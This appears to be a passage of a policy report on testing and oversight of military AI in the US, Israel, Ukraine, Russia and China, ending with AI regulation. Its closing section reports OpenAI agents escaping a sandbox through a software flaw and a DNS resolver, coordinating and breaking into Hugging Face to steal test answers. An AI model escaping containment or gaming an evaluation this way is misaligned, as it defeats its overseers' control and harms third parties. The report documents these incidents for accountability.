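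| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |

The May figures for the separate parts add up to only 89, and the other posts may have belonged to units that the reorganisation abolished. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time of the order, so the office went from 106 civilians to 30 civilian posts. Early press reports gave a lower starting figure. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the staff at 94, including military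 personnel. By any of these counts the cut was more than half. The office later recovered some posts, mostly in space and cyber, but land warfare still had about a quarter of its former number.

The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after ranging from 237 to 266 since 2021. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to watch them. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 45, so the number of programmes per post still rose from about 2.1 to 3.8. These figures understate the rise in programmes per worker, because the office also lost its contractors for a time.

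The staff who assess individual weapons, called action officers, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, often in fields they did not know well, such as electronic warfare. They also lost access for about two months to test data that the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses stores for the office. Military Times (2026) reported that the order abolished the senior posts that had given the office's deputies roughly the standing of a two-star general. Less senior staff now do those jobs alongside their own, which probably makes it harder for them to refuse a general who wants his weapon approved.

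The widest gap in oversight is in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route that lets the services build prototypes or field fairly mature technology within about five years while skipping many of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such programmes. Action officers worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires for major weapons. The gap predates Hegseth's order, but a smaller staff makes it harder to close. Fast-track programmes fall outside the office's formal mandate, and Congress had already given the office $10.6 million in 2024 to watch more of them.

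GAO found no case in which the cuts had let a faulty weapon reach the troops. Much of its evidence comes from the remaining staff, who have an interest in a bigger office. But the action officers feared that weapons would arrive with "undocumented" shortcomings, which are unlikely to show up within a year, and an office that watches fewer tests will also record fewer faults.

### Speed as a rule for military AI

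The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, adopted an AI strategy on 9 January. In it Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He told officials to put the latest models into use within 30 days of public release and to make this a main criterion for buying them. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

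The board can't waive the Pentagon test office's duties towards major weapons, because those duties are set by law. But many safety rules are only department policy, including the main directive on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, along with rules on data sharing, contracting and hiring, and told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

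He openly accepted some risk, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. He did not estimate either risk. He asked for measures of progress covering speed, use and effect on missions, but not errors or accidents, so officials could follow the strategy closely and never learn whether his judgement was right.

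President Trump gave safety more attention in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. It replaced a Biden memorandum and made "assurance" one of four pillars of policy, beside adoption, adaptation and accountability. Armed forces and intelligence agencies must make sure that their AI is reliable (it works as required under given conditions), robust (it keeps working in conditions it was not designed for), steerable (people can shape its aims) and controllable (people can monitor and correct it). The memorandum also requires testing. It gave officials 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons and 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods for review. Officials must publish the methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may be unable to judge how strict they are.

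In the memorandum, assurance also means that agencies must make sure no company can disable or materially alter an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from losing a tool during a battle, but it could also slow repairs, because a company that discovered a dangerous fault would need the government's approval before changing the model.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz, 2026) presents two differing views of how much the memorandum changes. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, sees it as a serious attempt to combine speed with safeguards. Under Biden, a civilian standards body led the testing of advanced models, and companies took part voluntarily. Trump moved testing inside the national security agencies and made assurance a condition of contracts. Michael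 Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who also worked on the study of wartime casualties, sees more continuity than change and doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) are more critical in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, complaining that Trump neither named an office responsible for assurance nor directed money to it. They also think a 30-day deadline could defeat its own purpose, because operators will avoid a model if nobody has found out where it goes wrong. Older military AI did one task and stayed the same, so a single round of testing could cover it. Generative models, the kind behind chatbots, do many tasks and change with each update, so testers need to keep checking them.

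The acceleration has been less complete than planned. Hegseth wanted the strategy's seven main projects to hold their first demonstrations within six months. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed this deadline in July and said nothing about the projects' progress.

### A thousand targets in a day

On 28 February 2026 the United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them (Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Maven with Anthropic's Claude model to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003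 invasion of Iraq. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Accounts differ on how much of the first day's targeting the software did. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reported that it produced hundreds of strike coordinates, helping American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. The armed forces may also have drawn up many targets before the war. But a thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, so even a large staff would have had to check each one quickly.

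On the campaign's first day a missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. American officials told The New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officers and others with knowledge of the bombing blamed human error, though many people had suspected AI. Investigators later found that an intelligence analyst's note about the school had gone unnoticed and that targeting systems did not share information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In July CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on some targets, including the school, was badly out of date (Libnanews, 2026).

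On this evidence, the school strike resulted mainly from a failure to check old data. Better AI might have found the note. But software that produces targets faster than people can check them makes this kind of mistake more dangerous, because it adds pressure to skip the warnings.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war, the American armed forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed troops were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely, found that it was wrong and called off the operation.

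Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and sent it out. Commanders are used to trusting reports in this format. NORAD's false alarms of June 1980 arose in a similar way, because its test message looked like a real attack warning.

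Officials found the error when they examined the report just before the operation, according to a CNN account quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst instead, which seems to be a misreading. The officials' check was not part of a formal test. The duty officers who dismissed false missile warnings during the Cold War could compare them with data from other sensors, but the officials in 2026 first had to discover that a chatbot had produced the claim.

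*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) made the incident public on CNN on 18 September, six days before Xi Jinping was due in Washington. Four people familiar with the incident spoke to CNN anonymously, and one called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it had "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). All the published accounts depend on CNN's four sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The chance of war is also hard to judge, since Beijing might have responded to a boarding with only a protest.

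Nobody has shown that Hegseth's strategy caused the mistake. CNN could not find out whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one, and an analyst might have done the same under the earlier rules. The strategy did aim to give all three million of the department's personnel access to leading AI models. Officials told CNN that parts of the government were using different tools under different orders and safety standards. The Pentagon test office would probably not have caught the error even at full strength, because it mainly assesses weapons rather than tools like an analyst's chatbot.

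### The case for speed

Defenders of these changes argue that slow testing also kills people. In a November 2025 speech Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", meaning that he would accept more faults in new equipment so that troops would not go into battle without it. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as calling barriers to testing and contracting "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The Pentagon's task force against small drones made the same argument when Hegseth ordered faster work on defences against them in October 2026. Its spokesperson said that it would not accept slow bureaucracy in the face of a fast-moving threat (Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

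History gives this argument some support. In February 2005, Marines in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 vehicles built to withstand roadside bombs, which were then killing many American troops. The Pentagon did not make such vehicles its top priority until May 2007. But the delay came mainly from officials who did not act on the request, not from testers. Even some critics of the AI strategy agree that the old system was too slow. Kane and Chaudhry, for example, say many of the barriers the Pentagon removed were long overdue for removal.

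Whether an army should finish testing equipment before issuing it depends heavily on whether it is at war. Suppose a new drone jammer would save five soldiers a month in wartime and a thorough test would take four months. If the army waited for the test, 20 more soldiers would die. If the test had a one in ten chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 30 people, it would save three lives on average, so the army should issue the jammer and test it while troops are using it. In peacetime the jammer would save nobody during those four months, so the army should test it first.

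Hegseth's case is therefore strongest for drone defences, which soldiers need now. It is weaker for weapons meant for a possible war with China, and for a rule that covers every new AI model, including those for office work. His supporters would answer that falling behind China could lead to many more deaths if that war came. That may be true, but it doesn't seem to justify cutting weapons testers, since more testers could finish the same tests sooner. The calculation also leaves out people who are not American soldiers. A false report about a ship endangers its crew, and possibly everyone a war would reach.

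### What Congress has done

Congress responded to the cuts while Republicans controlled both houses. The annual defence law for fiscal year 2026, passed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the test office to do its legal duties. The Senate Armed Services Committee had also asked for the GAO audit. In a statement accompanying a 2026 spending law, lawmakers then told the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but it had not done so by May.

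GAO made no formal recommendations but asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of fast-track and classified programmes, and whether the director has enough authority over the size of his own staff. Hegseth's order exposed these gaps. A legislature can give an office independence and still leave its budget and staff under the control of the department it judges.

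Warren and Norcross, both Democrats, went further in their letter of 12 August 2026, urging Hegseth to reverse the cuts and answer 26 questions by 26 August. They had also noticed that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. They wrote that the Pentagon had acted on none of the 13 recommendations in a December 2025 GAO audit of its testing policies.

American checks have exposed the problem much better than they have corrected it. Hegseth cut the office within days. GAO published its audit 13 months later, by which time the office had regained 15 of the 96 posts it had lost. It is unclear whether pressure from Congress brought those posts back. The audit still made public the number of testers, the number of programmes they watch and their complaints about the work, and the Pentagon could not stop GAO from publishing this information.

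The case of the Chinese ship reflects worse on democratic openness, because the public learned of it from a leak. The two senators who investigated the false missile warnings of June 1980 reported publicly within about four months. CNN's story about the ship came out several months after the event, with no official account. Outsiders can't tell from the story whether anyone has changed how analysts use chatbots.

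## Military AI in China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine

Few countries publish weapons-testing audits as detailed as those of the United States. Evidence about military AI elsewhere comes mostly from soldiers who talk to reporters, wreckage and official documents, and there is much more of it for countries at war.

China and Russia are autocracies, Russia under one man and China under a party that Xi Jinping increasingly dominates. Israel and Ukraine are democracies, with qualifications. The people of Gaza, who are most exposed to Israel's weapons, have no vote in Israeli elections. Ukraine postponed the presidential election due in 2024 because its law forbids elections under martial law. Its press still criticises the government, and protests in July 2025 forced the government to restore the independence of the country's anti-corruption agencies.

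AI weapons are difficult to test under any government. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) explains that AI models are brittle, meaning that they can fail badly in conditions that differ slightly from their training data. A weapon tested only in temperate Europe might do worse in East Asia, even if it was trained on pictures of both. No binding international standard covers how states design or test such weapons.

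### Israel and the Lavender list

Israel's army uses a program called the Gospel to suggest buildings to bomb and another, Lavender, to suggest people to target. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) write in *Code, Command, and Conflict* that both draw on satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. Israel has published no detailed rules for testing this software, but in 2023 it joined an American-led declaration that commits governments to test military AI rigorously throughout its life.

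In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported how the army had checked Lavender, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. His report appeared in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. The officers said Lavender had scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, based on habits shared with known militants, such as changing phones often. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

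The officers said that, about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's suggestions by hand and found about 90 percent correct. The army then let officers rely on Lavender's lists. An officer typically spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man.

If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such link. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. The officers also knew that Lavender sometimes mistook police, rescue workers, militants' relatives, people with the same name as a militant and people who had acquired a militant's old phone for militants. The error rate may at times have been above 10 percent, because the army sometimes lowered the score at which somebody counted as a militant, which added less certain names.

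The hand check was a short operational test, and it found a serious fault. Commanders could have required closer review of each name, but they accepted the error rate. Abraham's sources also said that the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. This deliberate policy made each mistake deadlier, because a whole family could die in a strike on a man who was not a militant.

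The army replied that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. It gave no error rate of its own. Abraham's account depends on anonymous sources, but The New York Times supported part of it in December 2024, reporting that an order of 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed.

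Another failure became public because the victim was famous. In November 2023 soldiers detained the poet Mosab Abu Toha as he was leaving northern Gaza with his family. The New York Times later reported that a facial recognition program had wrongly picked him out. The soldiers released him after two days and told him his interrogation had been a mistake.

Abraham's story appeared only about six months after the army began relying on Lavender, even though Israeli journalists must submit many security stories to a military censor. Publicity seems to have changed little, however. According to The New York Times, the army began tightening its limits on civilian deaths in November 2023, five months before anyone outside it had heard of Lavender. Israeli voters also had little reason to demand better checks, since the people the software endangered lived in Gaza.

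### How Ukraine corrects its drones

Many Ukrainian attack drones now steer themselves for the last part of a flight. The operator picks a target on a video screen, and the software locks on and keeps steering toward it even if Russian jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that the software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a crew would need about seven drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it.

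In this arrangement a person still chooses the target, but some Ukrainian drones can go further. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the Saker Scout, a small drone that the defence ministry approved in 2023. Its maker said it could recognise 64 kinds of Russian military equipment and had already attacked some on a small scale without an operator. Ukrainian officials usually say people decide whether to strike, but no public rule seems to require this.

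Ukraine's defence ministry has to approve a drone before the state can buy it in quantity. The government has shortened this process during the war, and much of the testing has moved to the front. Brave1, a state body that supports defence technology, connects companies with units willing to try their prototypes. Units earn points for strikes they can prove on video and can spend them on drones of their choice, so a company whose drones fail soon loses customers. Crews send complaints straight to the makers, who may change the software within weeks. In Ding's terms, this is the opposite of the waterfall method, and it resembles how Kessel Run developed its planning software.

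Fixing weapons at the front works best for faults that crews notice and care about, such as a drone losing its lock on a tank. Nobody earns points for reporting that a drone hit a farmer's car, and Ukraine does not publish how often its guided drones hit the wrong target. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that constantly adjusting a weapon to one battlefield may also make it less reliable elsewhere. That matters to foreign buyers who treat use in Ukraine as proof of quality.

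Ukraine's most visible correction involved a much simpler weapon, the mortar round. In November 2024, the government withdrew about 100,000 Ukrainian-made rounds after soldiers and journalists complained that they were failing to explode or falling short. Investigators arrested factory managers and officials in April 2025. That August, the anti-corruption agencies accused a member of parliament and several officials of taking kickbacks on drone contracts. Outside bodies could therefore still check weapons purchases while elections were suspended.

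### Russian munitions that find their own targets

Russia's defence ministry approved principles for AI weapons in 2022 and presented them at United Nations talks in Geneva the next year. In them the ministry promises human control, but Russia argues that each state should decide what form that control takes.

The best-documented Russian test involved the Uran-9, a remotely controlled armoured vehicle with a cannon and missiles, which the army tested in Syria. In 2018 a researcher from a defence ministry institute described the results at a conference in St Petersburg. Operators had lost contact with the vehicle 19 times, twice for as long as an hour and a half. They could control it from only a few hundred metres away, although its designers had promised several kilometres, and it could not fire accurately while moving. He thought such vehicles would not be useful in ordinary combat for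 another 10 to 15 years. Russia, a personalist autocracy, had tested the weapon in realistic conditions and let an expert describe its faults, but the army still accepted it into service in January 2019.

Criticism has become more dangerous since then. Since March 2022, Russian courts have been able to imprison people for spreading what the authorities consider false information about the armed forces. In September 2024 two well-known drone operators died after their commander broke up their unit and sent them into an infantry assault. They had recorded a video blaming their reassignment on a conflict with him. Pro-war bloggers protested and the defence minister ordered an inquiry, so public anger still had some effect. But the case also showed other drone crews that quarrelling with a commander could get them sent into an assault.

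Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target, as widely used in Ukraine and reportedly able to find targets by itself. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a newer drone, the V2U, which it said could search for and choose targets without an operator. The V2U navigated by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, and ran on an American Nvidia processor in a Chinese-made computer. The Ukrainians' account of the components is good evidence because they had taken apart wreckage. The wreckage is much weaker evidence of how the software distinguishes a tank from a tractor or how Russia tested it, and Ukrainian intelligence officers have an interest in making the weapon sound alarming.

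Outsiders also struggle to count Russian drone failures because Russian crews attack civilians on purpose. A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that they had done so systematically in and around Kherson. When a civilian car is hit, nobody outside the unit can easily tell whether the drone malfunctioned.

Russia has still improved its drones quickly. In 2024 the defence ministry set up Rubikon, a drone centre that fights at the front, trains other units and works with developers. Its crews became known for hunting Ukrainian drone operators and supply vehicles. Like Ukraine's scheme, Rubikon gives developers fast reports on what works in combat, and neither country needed a free press to set up this feedback.

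### What China has written about unreliable AI

China has published several papers on military AI but few rules. Mishra and colleagues found that the United States, Britain and India had adopted formal principles for military AI and that China had not, although a position paper China presented at the United Nations called in general terms for safe and controllable use. At the Geneva talks in 2018, Chinese diplomats said they would consider banning autonomous weapons, but only those that were lethal, acted without any human intervention, could not be switched off, killed indiscriminately and learned in ways that went beyond human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that definitions this extreme exclude most of the systems already in use.

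Chinese military writers have been more open about the technology's faults. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for a 2024 study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. The writers worried that the armed forces lacked good combat data, that an enemy could deceive or hack AI systems, and that commanders would not know when to trust software whose reasoning they could not follow. China has not fought a major war since 1979, which partly explains the shortage of data. The articles show that Chinese experts understand why testing matters, but they are weaker evidence that the armed forces test thoroughly, since an author may describe a gap in the hope of getting money to fill it.

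Little else is public about Chinese practice. In 2024 researchers linked to the armed forces described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work that they had built on an early version of Meta's Llama model, using about 100,000 military dialogues. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports on a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which showed researchers training defence systems on the output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This saves time, but a system trained this way can inherit the original model's errors, and its testers cannot examine the data that caused them. No Chinese accident with military AI has become public, but with so little reporting, this is almost no evidence of how many have happened.

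### Does the party want weapons that decide for themselves?

Some analysts expect the Chinese Communist Party to be wary of autonomous weapons because it keeps such close control over the armed forces. Political commissars share command with officers, and the party keeps nearly all nuclear warheads away from their launchers. The party could not control a drone that chose its own targets after losing contact with headquarters. A commentary in the armed forces' newspaper, PLA Daily, argued in late 2024 that AI should carry out plans made by people. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

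Others expect the party to welcome autonomy because it distrusts its officers. Chinese military papers have for years carried complaints that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises, failings known as the "five incapables". Software could make up for weak commanders, and it cannot take bribes, plot a coup or refuse an order. General Xu Qinxian refused one in 1989, when he was told to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and a military court sent him to prison.

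Both arguments are plausible because they concern different kinds of AI. Software that helps headquarters plan a battle or monitor its officers shifts discretion from them to the centre, so a suspicious leader should favour it. A weapon that selects targets when its link is cut takes discretion away from the centre too. On this reasoning, China would adopt the first kind, such as ChatBIT, faster. But a war over Taiwan would involve heavy jamming, which has pushed Ukraine and Russia towards drones that can finish an attack alone. The party might then decide that it had to be less cautious.

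Neither argument is a reason to expect careful testing. A leader who trusts software over his officers still depends on them to tell him when it is wrong, and Xi's purges have given Chinese officers reason to keep quiet.

### Votes at the United Nations

In December 2024 the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed, according to the United Nations. A year later the vote was 164 to 6, as the United States, Israel and Burundi joined the opponents. On the same day the Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in general and a new one demanding human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The table shows the positions of the four countries, with the United States for comparison, based on the votes in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of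 Its First Committee* (2025). "Not against" covers votes in favour and absences and, for the nuclear command resolution, abstentions.

| Text | For–against–abstaining | China | Russia | Israel | Ukraine | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against | Against | Not against | Against |
| Military AI in general, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Not against | Against | Against | Not against | Against |
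| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Not against | Against | Against | Not against | Against |
| A Coruña summit declaration, February 2026 | 45 signatories | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |

These positions do not follow regime type. Israel voted with Russia on all three resolutions, while China, an autocracy, opposed none of them. Five of the nine countries that voted against the resolution on nuclear command were democracies (Argentina, Britain, France, Israel and the United States). Six of the nine nuclear-armed states opposed it, so having the weapons predicted a country's vote better than regime type did, much as with the resolution on anti-satellite tests.

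A change of government can matter more than the type of regime. The United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 and opposed a similar one in 2025. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States said the resolution might lead to a global system of central control over the technology. China's milder votes committed it to little, because the resolutions are not binding.

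### Summits and the Geneva talks

Pledges at the summits on responsible military AI follow regime type to some extent. More than 50 countries endorsed the statement from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies. The United States supported both statements, but China supported only the first. At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of 20 principles, but neither the United States nor China did. The principles included risk assessments, robust testing and proper training, according to The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*.

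Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 countries, most of them democracies. The list also includes Morocco, as well as Pakistan, where the army dominates politics. The link with democracy may partly reflect alliances, since American allies hosted all three summits and Russia was not invited to the first two. Alliances can also discourage signing. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that delegates thought tension between Washington and Europe had made some countries hesitate.

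Only a treaty could bind the main military powers, and they have resisted one. The countries that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years. Around 100 of its 128 members wanted binding rules when they met in Geneva in November 2026, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Because the convention works by consensus, any one member can block the result. Russia insisted on dropping the words "prohibitions and restrictions", according to Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency quoted in Deen (2026), *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

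On 4 December 2026, at a UN conference, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons asked nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

### War and the speed of fielding

War explains the speed of fielding better than regime type does. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list examples of military AI from public information up to 2024. All six of the Russian, Israeli and Ukrainian systems were in use, while none of the three Chinese ones had gone beyond demonstration. The list is short and probably overstates the contrast. Outsiders learn about weapons when armies use them, so China may have fielded systems that they have not seen. Some of the Russian entries are also doubtful examples of AI, since the Geran-2 drone mostly flew to coordinates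 that its crew had entered in advance.

Changes within a single country are better evidence because regime type stays constant. Israel had Lavender before October 2023. Abraham's sources say the army used it only as an aid to analysts until the war began, then let officers act on its lists within weeks. Ukraine shortened its approval process after Russia invaded.

Ukraine had a stronger reason for haste than Israel did. Ukrainian soldiers were dying for lack of working drones, so long testing would have led to more deaths. Checking Lavender's names for longer would mainly have delayed the bombing of suspected junior militants, many of them at home with their families, though the army could argue that some would have attacked Israeli troops in the meantime.

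The United States complicates the combat explanation. Four of the 12 American systems on the list were already in use by 2024, and Hegseth ordered faster adoption of AI in January 2026, the month before the campaign against Iran began. Fear of a future war with China, along with plenty of money, seems to have had some of the same effect as being at war. China also fears a war with the United States and has the money to prepare for one. If, while still at peace, it began to field large numbers of weapons that select their own targets, rivalry would be a better explanation than combat, and the theory that the party values control too much to allow such weapons would be wrong.

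## Government oversight of companies that build advanced AI

Governments ran their own nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but private companies build most of the world's advanced AI, and armed forces buy or adapt it. The record of the weapons programmes therefore applies only in part. A government that regulates a company is judging someone else's work, so it has less reason to hide a failure than the Atomic Energy Commission had after Castle Bravo. The victims of a company's accident can complain publicly and sue, as American soldiers could not. But companies can withhold information as trade secrets, much as governments do by classifying it, and freedom of information laws rarely apply to companies.

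*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that AI companies are setting their own limits on acceptable risk. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered the analysis of nuclear risks, thought that experts in a democracy should measure a risk and let society decide whether to accept it. He proposed that nuclear power should never expose the public to more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. No legislature has set a comparable limit for AI. The paper makes Cold War decisions about risk sound more democratic than they were, since nobody asked the people of Rongelap or Hanford what risk they would accept.

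### The rules in late 2026

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main instruments | State laws in California, New York and Illinois | AI Act and a code of practice for general-purpose models | Rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI |
| Tests before release | Companies must explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risk | Required for the most capable models | Required for public services that could sway opinion |
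| Who runs them | The company | The company, usually with outside evaluators | The company or an assessor it hires, then officials |
| Incident reports | To the state, for a narrow set of incidents | To the EU's AI Office, for serious incidents | To the authorities, mainly about illegal content |
| What the public sees | Safety frameworks and a report on each new model | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk | Names of approved services |
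| Military use | Outside the state laws' main purpose | Excluded | Outside the rules |

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so companies' main duties come from the states. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), prepared for the state legislature, notes that the bill sets no standard for how companies assess or reduce the risk of catastrophe. *SB 53* requires companies to send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of the danger from models they use only internally. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's federal contract, which could matter for military work.

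*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach. AI changes quickly and the companies know most about it, so the law lets them design their own precautions but makes them produce evidence that can inform later rules. Government is meant to check what they report. The report concedes that California still needs better evaluators and fuller incident reports. Checking also depends on whistleblowers, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had narrowed the group of employees the law protects. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the emergency office to omit from its own reports trade secrets and anything that could compromise cybersecurity or national security.

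The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, companies offering the most capable general-purpose models in Europe have had to evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover in August 2026, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Meta refused to sign. The Act excludes AI built or used solely for military, defence or national security purposes.

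China requires the most of companies before a public release, but its tests concentrate on what a chatbot says. Under technical guidance from 2024, a company had to check at least 1,000 of its model's answers against a list of 31 risks, including threats to the political system, and at least 90 percent had to pass. Local internet regulators then tested the model with their own questions. A model could pass these tests and still be good at hacking. In 2025, officials published a voluntary framework that does discuss loss of control over AI.

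RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (January 2025) noted that all three Chinese AI regulations required some kind of incident reporting. The generative AI rules, for example, require companies to report illegal content. Since November 2025, a separate rule has given network operators four hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents, so Chinese officials might learn of an AI hacking attack sooner than Californian officials would. Neither rule requires public disclosure.

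All three systems are weakest on models that a company uses only in its own laboratories, which include its newest and least tested ones. China's generative AI rules do not cover these models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the Californian and European rules, covers them only "in some cases".

### How OpenAI's accidents became public

In summer 2026 OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack. It switched off some safeguards and put the models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no internet access. AI agents running on the models found a previously unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up, and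 that 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July.

OpenAI stopped training its models for two weeks and tightened its controls. Then, on 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found that its sandbox could reach a DNS resolver, the service that turns web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). Five days later, OpenAI published a report saying it had paused training and testing of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS 2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case, the written argument that the work was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, with live internet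 access blocked (Radar Digital 2026, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*).

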